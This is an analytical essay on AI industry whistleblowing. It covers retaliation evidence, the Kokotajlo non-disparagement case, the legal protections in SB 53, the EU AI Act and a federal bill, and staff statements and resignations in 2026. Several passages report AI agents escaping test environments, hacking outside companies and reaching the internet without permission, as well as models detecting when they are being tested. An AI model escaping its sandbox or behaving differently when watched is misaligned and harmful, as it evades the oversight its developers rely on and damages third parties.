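Dyck and colleagues also found signs that money encourages people to report. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies do a lot of business with the US government, and people who expose fraud against the government can legally receive a share of the money it recovers. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 87% of whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive and only 27% a financial one. But four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have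 paid them, so the sample is poor evidence of how many more people would report if they expected a reward.

Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any fine. They take the idea from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fine. Few receive anything, since the SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. The sums could also be small in AI. The highest fine under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. Someone who warned of a danger that broke no law would get nothing, because there would be no fine.

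A worried employee can't use these percentages to predict what will happen to her, because both studies start from cases that became public. Suppose that 1,000 people raise concerns with their managers. The managers deal with 900 of the concerns quietly and punish 5% of the people who raised them. The other 100 people don't get their concerns resolved and go to the press, and their employers punish 60% of them. A researcher who collects cases from newspapers will find a retaliation rate of 60%, although the rate among everyone who raised a concern is 10.5%.

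Selection can also hide retaliation. If a company dismisses someone and then pays her to keep quiet, she may never appear on a list of whistleblowers. People who expect harsh punishment may not speak at all, so those who do speak may have kinder bosses or larger savings than most. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only well-known whistleblowers who succeeded. Even if the sample were representative, it has only 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

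Potential whistleblowers mostly hear about the famous cases too. An employee who has read about death threats and ruined careers may expect worse treatment than she would get, just as people overestimate other dangers they can easily picture. At least 43% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample feared retaliation, but all of them still blew the whistle.

### What AI staff stand to lose

Leading AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. Employees usually earn these over several years, and those who leave or are dismissed lose the shares they haven't yet earned. Even the shares they have earned are hard to sell if the company is private. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that employees often have to wait for a sale organized by the company. The company therefore has financial leverage even over people who have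 already left.

The AI industry is also small, and Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences because so many people in it know one another. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI, so one person's warning can put two jobs at risk. Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country.

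Retaliation can be very hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues probably have to decide whether to raise their own concerns without knowing whether she was fired for raising hers.

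### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

The best-known person to face this pressure is Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI. He resigned in April 2024 and wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize it, and those who refused could lose their vested shares. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the wording was broad enough to forbid criticism based on public facts.

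Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises staff at AI companies, reports that this was 85% of his family's net worth. News of the agreements broke in May 2024, and OpenAI quickly apologized and promised not to enforce them. By then, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites.

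In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It listed dangers ranging from misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction. The signatories argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and governments knew too little to provide it, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But they said confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. They added that whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal activity, but many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated".

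The letter asked companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that people had already earned
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed

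The last request is the most demanding for a company, because competitors can also read any information it makes public. Bullock and Arnold support legal protection for whistleblowers but warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors.

Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. AIWI says California's AI safety law and a federal bill address problems that Kokotajlo helped to expose, though it admits that nobody knows how much his case influenced them.

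### What the law protects

AI staff have more legal protection now than they did in 2024, but that protection depends heavily on where they work, what their job is and whom they tell.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Some of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees in California | Breaches of the law and, for some staff, catastrophic dangers | Contractors, outside testers and disclosures to the press |
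| EU rules, covering AI since August 2026 | Employees, contractors and suppliers whose contracts fall under EU law | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Staff on American contracts |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and serious dangers | Many outside testers, breaches of state law and disclosures to the press |

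Under SB 53, any employee in California can report a company that breaks the law, for example by misleading the public about catastrophic risks or ignoring its own published safety plan. If a danger breaks no law, only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report it. LawAI says it's unclear whether this means only a few safety specialists or also others, such as everyone who works on information security. A programmer on another team who notices something alarming may have no protection, and is also the least likely to be blamed for keeping quiet.

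SB 53 covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve an AI giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The law therefore doesn't cover a cyberattack that a person orders, however large it is.

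In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it's unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and told the authorities. To be protected in California, she would have needed good reason to believe either that the break-out could cause a catastrophe or that the company was breaking the law.

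LawAI also doubts that the penalties will deter anyone. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. Employees can sue for damages too, which probably worries companies more. But winning in court doesn't always repair a career. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but AIWI reports that he was still unemployed in 2026.

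METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that a new Illinois law will provide largely the same protections as California's from January 2027. One clause bans retaliation for reporting any violation of the law but doesn't say who must receive the report, so it might protect someone who goes to the press. New York's AI bill contained whistleblower protections in May 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), but the final law has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). However, LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law already protects people who report a serious danger, even if it threatens only one person, so a worried engineer there may be better protected than one in California.

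The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. Staff can write to the European Commission's AI Office through an online tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and normally to give feedback within three months. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the office can demand documents, examine models and fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

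An engineer in San Francisco who learns of a breach through her work can use the tool, but European law won't protect her from dismissal if she has an American contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed an EU code that commits them not to retaliate against employees who report serious risks to the authorities. That commitment may help her, but it is weaker than a right she can enforce in court.

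The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to take these rights away, and someone who proved retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay.

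Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to several details. An employee reporting a danger would also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The bill doesn't mention shares, so someone in Kokotajlo's position might have to spend years in court to find out whether losing them counted as retaliation. Nor does it explicitly protect visas. Researchers at outside organizations that test models without pay from the company would probably not be protected either.

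The ban on using confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers would mainly help people who had already spoken. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to forbid companies from writing such agreements at all, because an employee who doesn't know that a threat is unenforceable will still fear it. The SEC already has a rule like this for finance, and one company paid an $18 million penalty under it.

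The bill had not passed by August 2026. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections.

However, whistleblower protections are not the first priority even for groups that want strict AI rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups set out the minimum that an AI law should contain (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards and independent audits, and listed whistleblower protection among other measures that deserved attention.

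Binding standards would also help whistleblowers by giving them something definite to report and someone with the power to act on it. At present, a Californian may report a catastrophic danger to an attorney general who has no clear authority to intervene unless a company has broken the law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

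Reports of unlikely dangers have the least certain protection. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill sets a minimum probability, so an engineer who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe can't be sure that a court would call the danger "substantial". Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. Excluding these reports may be a reasonable way to stop people from disclosing company secrets over a vague fear, but many of the worst dangers from AI are still speculative, and waiting for stronger evidence could leave no time to prevent them.

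### Whether staff trust internal channels

Managers can resolve many concerns without involving a court or a regulator. SB 53 requires large AI companies to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported the danger every month and its directors every quarter. Staff can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger is real. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim if the company finds out who she is and retaliates.

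Some AI staff know little about these channels or don't trust them. In mid-2025, five of the six leading companies that AIWI's campaign targeted did not publish their whistleblowing policies. *Call on AI Companies*, the campaign's appeal, quotes an insider who knew little about his company's procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking about them can itself suggest that one has a concern to report. Another insider expected that using the official channel would bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal.

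These are remarks from a few people chosen by an organization that campaigns on the subject. Better evidence may come from an anonymous survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Meta and xAI. AIWI says the survey covers barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns, and that a report will follow, but it doesn't appear to have published any results yet. Selection bias will be a problem there too, because the most frightened employees may not risk answering and satisfied ones may not bother.

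AI companies have given employees some reason for distrust. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements, but that the channel runs through its legal team. The same lawyers would defend the company in a dispute over a complaint. AIWI says that an AI company, which it didn't name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. It also says that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to compare leaked news stories with staff messages and identify possible sources.

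In Beri and Baker's sample of whistleblowers, half made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, says nearly all of them tried an official channel before approaching the press. A company that wants to hear about problems before journalists do therefore has a selfish reason to make its reporting channel work.

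### How sacrifice persuades

The losses that discourage people from speaking can make those who do speak more convincing. Speakers sometimes gain by persuading others of things they don't believe themselves. In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people have evolved to protect themselves against this by paying special attention to actions that would leave a speaker worse off if he didn't mean what he said. He called these actions credibility-enhancing displays. For example, a man who says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe to eat gives his neighbours much better evidence if he eats one himself.

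Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested the theory in 2018 with a programme that encouraged households in 58 American towns to install solar panels. Volunteer organizers in each town promoted the panels to other residents. Organizers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8% more households than organizers who hadn't.

The volunteers chose whether to install panels, so those who did might have succeeded because they were more energetic or lived in sunnier streets. Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with a total of 1,805 people, who read about organizers with or without panels. The results supported Henrich's explanation. People were more willing to install panels when the organizer had done so, because they thought she really believed in them.

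Speakers can lose credibility when they don't follow their own advice. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked Americans to consider a climate researcher's advice on saving energy. When the researcher had a large carbon footprint, participants found him less credible and were less inclined to cut their own energy use. People may take his habits as a sign of how urgent he thinks the problem is, even though how often he flies has no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. The same researchers reported in 2019 that a speaker could undo much of the damage by reducing his footprint.

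Kokotajlo's refusal to sign fits Henrich's theory. Critics often suspect that warnings about AI are meant to make the companies' products sound powerful, but a person who only wanted to promote OpenAI would not have risked 85% of his family's wealth for the right to criticize it. He did not lose the money in the end, because OpenAI decided not to enforce the agreement. His refusal is just as strong as evidence, because he made it before he knew that the company would back down.

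A warner who makes a sacrifice may also gain admirers, speaking invitations or a new career. Three of the six named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection later founded organizations. A listener should therefore compare what the warner expected to lose with what she could expect to gain. Kokotajlo faced a possible immediate loss of $2 million, while any later fame was uncertain.

A sacrifice can show that a person believes something, but not that the belief is true. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they sincerely but wrongly believed that Christ would return that October.

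A person's sincere belief is stronger evidence the more likely she is to hold it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose listeners think there is a 10% chance that a particular AI system is dangerous. They also think an informed employee would believe in the danger 60% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. If they become certain that she believes in it, they should raise their estimate from 10% to about 18%. After that, a greater sacrifice should not raise it further, and she would have to offer evidence or better arguments to persuade them.

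### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In early September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. A few days later, Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi ended his strike for health reasons after about a week. Reichstadter ended his after about a month. Neither company agreed to the demands.

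Hardly anyone would go without food for a month to promote a technology company, so the hunger strikes gave people who think fear of AI is mostly marketing good evidence that the men meant what they said. Reichstadter had also climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the loss of abortion rights. Someone who makes large sacrifices for several causes is clearly sincere, but we can infer less from his sacrifices about how dangerous he thinks AI is compared with other problems.

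The executives had less to learn from the strikes, because Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already signed the 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They disagreed with the protesters about what a company should do while its competitors carry on, and a hunger strike gives no reason to favor either side of that disagreement.

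The solar organizers also had an advantage over the hunger strikers, because they were asking neighbours to do what they had just done themselves. Someone moved by Reichstadter's protest could write to a politician or join a campaign, but Reichstadter had not shown that either would help.

A hunger strike may also put some people off. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests, such as blocking a motorway, made people less sympathetic to the protesters' cause. Hunger strikers harm only themselves, so the result may not apply to them. Nobody seems to have measured how the AI hunger strikes affected public opinion.

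### Can staff who stay believe their own warnings?

Critics also judge AI staff who warn of catastrophe by what they sacrifice, saying they would resign if they really thought that AI might kill everyone. This charge is likely to persuade audiences for the same reason that flying hurts a climate researcher's credibility. A large salary makes the charge more persuasive, because it is an obvious alternative explanation for staying.

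But staying is strong evidence that an employee is insincere only if most sincere people would resign, and it's hard to see how the critics could know that. For example, if 30% of staff who sincerely fear a catastrophe resign, compared with 10% of those who only say they fear it, a listener who thought an employee was 50% likely to be sincere should lower that estimate only to about 44% when she stays.

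Many sincere people stay at AI companies because they think they can do more good inside. A safety researcher might believe that if she left, the company would replace her with someone less careful, raising the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to an expected 8,000 deaths, so she would have a strong reason to stay. If she thought her work was speeding up dangerous research and raising the risk by the same amount, she would have an equally strong reason to leave. She could put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10% in either case, since her decision depends on whether she thinks she raises or lowers it.

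An employee who stays can also see unreleased models and unpublished test results, while a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. And she can consistently work for one company while wanting governments to set rules for all of them, just as someone can favour higher taxes while paying only what she owes. The climate researcher's case is different because he didn't follow the advice on saving energy that he gave other people.

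But someone who would lose $2 million in shares by leaving has a strong motive to conclude that she does more good by staying, and she may sincerely believe this without having examined it well. And if every engineer reasons that someone worse would take his place, they may all keep building a system they would prefer to stop building, even though the company could not easily replace them if they left together.

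A listener can ask what else a warner has risked, as well as whether she has resigned. Nanda signed the 2024 letter while still at Google DeepMind, which an employee who cared only about his career would probably not have done. It also helps to know whether the warner works on making AI safer or more powerful, and whether she has ever opposed a launch her bosses wanted.

She could also say in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model that had failed the company's safety tests. Someone who cared only about the salary would have little reason to make such a promise. If the company then released the model and she stayed without giving a good reason, her listeners would be right to trust her less.

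## How AI company staff came to voice their fears in public

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024, but only one of the current employees gave his name. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement about where their own work might lead, as did several of their bosses. By September, senior researchers were writing on social media that AI might kill everyone. Many of them had probably worried about this for years, so we need to explain why they said it publicly in 2026.

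### The July statement

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Its signatories warned that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

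The staff wanted to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement had 1,224 signatures the day after it appeared, 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*) and nearly 1,400 by early September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did several of the company's other founders. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording.

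Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed the statement. These rates are rough, and the totals presumably include many people whom nobody asked to sign. Still, about nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign, and fear of the boss is an unlikely reason because their chief executive had signed. Some may have disagreed with the statement, while others may have had no strong opinion or never seen it.

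### Why so mild a request drew executives

Mowshowitz thinks the wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. The statement called for preparation instead of action, used the new word "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not mention human extinction. Someone could therefore sign it without agreeing that the danger was already large or that the time to slow down had come.

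The request also did not commit the executives' own companies to anything. The government would have to act, and any rules that followed would presumably apply to their competitors as well.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which Amodei also signed, was easy to sign for a different reason. It mentioned extinction but made no specific request. The statement explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. "Pacing the Frontier" made a specific request but didn't mention extinction. A statement that did both would have been a harder test of what executives were willing to say.

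Nate Soares called the 2026 statement "softpedaling". He wrote that if experts were arguing over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately. Its engineers would look bad, he said, if they began a joint statement by praising the commutes it could provide. He wanted the AI statement to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it.

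Soares is right that an executive's signature on such a mild text is little evidence of how frightened he is, because an executive who only wanted to look responsible would also sign it. But the mild wording may have helped junior staff. An engineer whose manager objects to her talking about a slowdown can now point out that the chief executive signed a statement about preparing for one.

### Coxon's resignation

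On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that he had signed the July statement. In his resignation post on X he went much further, writing that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives".

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon's account of what insiders say in private. He said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to him, many executives and senior researchers word this carefully for the press to sound sensible, but tell colleagues that they are afraid.

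Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, so he kept none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

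Coxon's charge was narrower than many headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under so much pressure, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. He disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to the race.

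### How his colleagues and employer replied

Coxon was fairly junior, and his post gained attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.) Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

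The CNN story *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) mistakenly reports that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at under 10%. Axios and Stanciuc both quote his post, in which he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Hubinger soon clarified, in a second post that many readers of the first will not have seen, that he was talking about future systems. He pointed to a report in which Anthropic says that present AI has little chance of gaining that kind of power. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from existing models "low".

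Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Drake Thomas, who also works on safety there, said he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

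Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and was building some of the industry's strongest safeguards. This fit what Amodei had been saying. In February he had told the New York Times that he expected something to go wrong with somebody's AI system, "Hopefully not ours". He also proposed putting independent watchdogs inside AI companies.

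### Firings and a departure at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the July hack. By their account, Wang coined the term "pacing".

Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the hack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, and gave no details. Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to it for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

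OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired each broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company gave no further details. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't either. The three warned that the firings were already making people at OpenAI less willing to speak up.

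That same week, David Robinson announced that he had left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then fixes them. He thought this method guaranteed periodic failures, and that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

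Robinson's criticism is easier to check than Coxon's because it is about how the company works now. If he is right, OpenAI is likely to keep discovering incidents only after they happen, and the incidents are likely to become more serious.

### How well the threshold model fits

A few staff spoke out well before the summer, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February with a letter saying the world was in danger. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a researcher who resigned that month over advertising in ChatGPT and an engineer who posted about the threat he felt from AI. These warnings drew a much smaller response than Coxon did.

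Hardly anyone who signed the July statement had to go first or stand alone in public. It had more than 1,200 names within a day, so the organizers must have collected most of them beforehand. Signing together also made employees harder to fire. A company can fire one critic and give another reason, but Anthropic could hardly have fired the 546 employees in the early count, even if Amodei had not been among them.

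The statement gained about 100 names in the first few days and fewer than 80 in the following five weeks. A cascade of signatures should have kept the total climbing, but most people willing to sign this text had apparently done so almost immediately.

The September statements look more like a cascade, at least in part. Coxon's post prompted replies from Hubinger and Marks, and dozens of others in the industry then supported him publicly. But Clark wrote before Coxon did, and so did Pachocki, who had published an essay two days earlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". All of them had seen the same summer of rapid progress and security incidents, so some might have spoken that week even if nobody else had.

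Pluralistic ignorance explains less of the staff's silence than one might expect, because they knew what their friends thought. A researcher who had recently left an AI company told CNN that people regularly discussed the danger at parties in Silicon Valley, and that a newcomer would notice within hours how many were worried. CNN's report of 16 September, which Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes at length, also describes an employee whose fears about AI kept them awake at night. They lacked a safe way to voice these fears where a manager or a journalist could hear.

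*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves during meetings because they feared for their reputations. That was in late October, after all the publicity. Apparently, a person can sign a statement with a thousand others and still be reluctant to delay a meeting by raising a concern.

### Why they spoke in 2026

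The simplest explanation is that staff had new evidence of danger. OpenAI's agents had attacked real companies, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that systems at Anthropic and Meta had also left their test environments and reached the internet without permission. Altman said the July hack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Coxon also mentioned these incidents, and said that he now dealt every day at work with models that could detect when they were being tested.

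The hack can be only part of the explanation, though it fits the timing well. On 4 June, before the hack, Anthropic had already called for a way to coordinate a pause. The organizers had probably also started before OpenAI's disclosure, since a week would have been a short time to write a statement, agree on the wording with several companies and gather over a thousand names. The hack more likely persuaded people to sign than gave anyone the idea.

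The hack partly served as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky thought would never come. It gave worried people a public event to point to, so they no longer had to rely on forecasts alone. But people still disagreed about what to do. Some concluded that companies should stop, others that governments should prepare to slow them down, and OpenAI started training a more powerful model on 28 August.

A second explanation is that public warnings could benefit the company financially. Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and reporters expected a valuation of up to $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing. Warnings could work as marketing because a product that might end the world sounds extremely powerful. They could also lead to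 strict regulation that keeps out smaller competitors.

These motives could explain why a company endorses a mild statement, but they don't explain well why an employee would resign before his shares vest, or why the head of alignment would tell future investors that his company has no plan. The companies may also have endorsed the statement partly because their most valuable staff wanted them to. Top AI researchers are so scarce that the best have received offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people.

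A third possible explanation is that this bargaining power may not last. Staff told CNN that they were speaking now partly because they would lose influence as AI learned to do their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. A researcher who could halt a project by resigning this year might be easy to replace in two years. If waiting a year would halve her influence, she should wait only if she expects the extra evidence to make her at least twice as persuasive.

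Fear of losing influence explains why staff felt urgency, but not why they fear extinction. It also gives them a selfish reason to want slower automation, since their jobs are at stake. The new evidence probably did the most to change what people were willing to say. Senior researchers could speak more safely because they had bargaining power, and they had a reason not to wait because they expected to lose it.

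### The sceptics' case

The journalists who criticized Coxon mostly wanted details. Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without proof of specific negligence that somebody could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle, because everything he had revealed was already public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon named no project to shut down and no law to pass. When a friend asked Forlini what to do about the coming apocalypse, she could find no answer in his post.

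Part of this criticism misses Coxon's point. He was predicting that competition would lead companies to cut corners, so he could not yet have screenshots of them doing it. Sharing the kind of proof his critics wanted would also have been risky, since neither SB 53 nor the federal whistleblower bill covers disclosures to the press.

But the critics are right that his post gave ordinary readers nothing to do, and frightening messages work better when they include a remedy. Coxon later answered questions online and suggested pressing for more transparency at AI companies. He also said that going slower could reduce the risk to 0%, which is hard to believe when nobody knows how large the risk is.

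In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a similar warning from a former OpenAI engineer, who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself uncontrollably. That forecast was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust precise dates from insiders. It is a weaker reason to dismiss a 10% chance over ten years, because most such warnings will come to nothing even if the figure is right.

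Coxon's OpenAI shares are a conflict of interest and a fair reason for suspicion, since they could gain value if people come to think AI is extremely powerful. But they are a poor explanation for what he did. Suppose, using invented figures, that they were worth $2 million and that he gave up $500,000 in Anthropic shares by leaving early. His post accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and it would have to raise the company's value by 25% just to make up for his loss. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that would be an increase of $250 billion.

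Thomas's offer to give up his equity is much weaker evidence of sincerity than Coxon's resignation, because he gave up nothing by making it. Both men could be sincere and the 10% figure could still be wrong. Axios's editors admitted that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but after talking to dozens of insiders over several months, they thought it would be reckless to ignore the warnings.

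### What had changed by December

The public warnings did not stop the AI race. OpenAI paused parts of its development because of the July hack, before most of the warnings. At the end of August, it began training a new model that was significantly more powerful than anything it had released, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

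Staff seem to have had more effect on their companies' politics. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give a further $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry, but dropped the plan after some researchers publicly criticized the group. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill that would require independent audits. Employees say they helped bring about the company's support for these bills. The company says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and other insiders told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash. All three explanations could be true, though the employees' account is partly a claim about their own importance.

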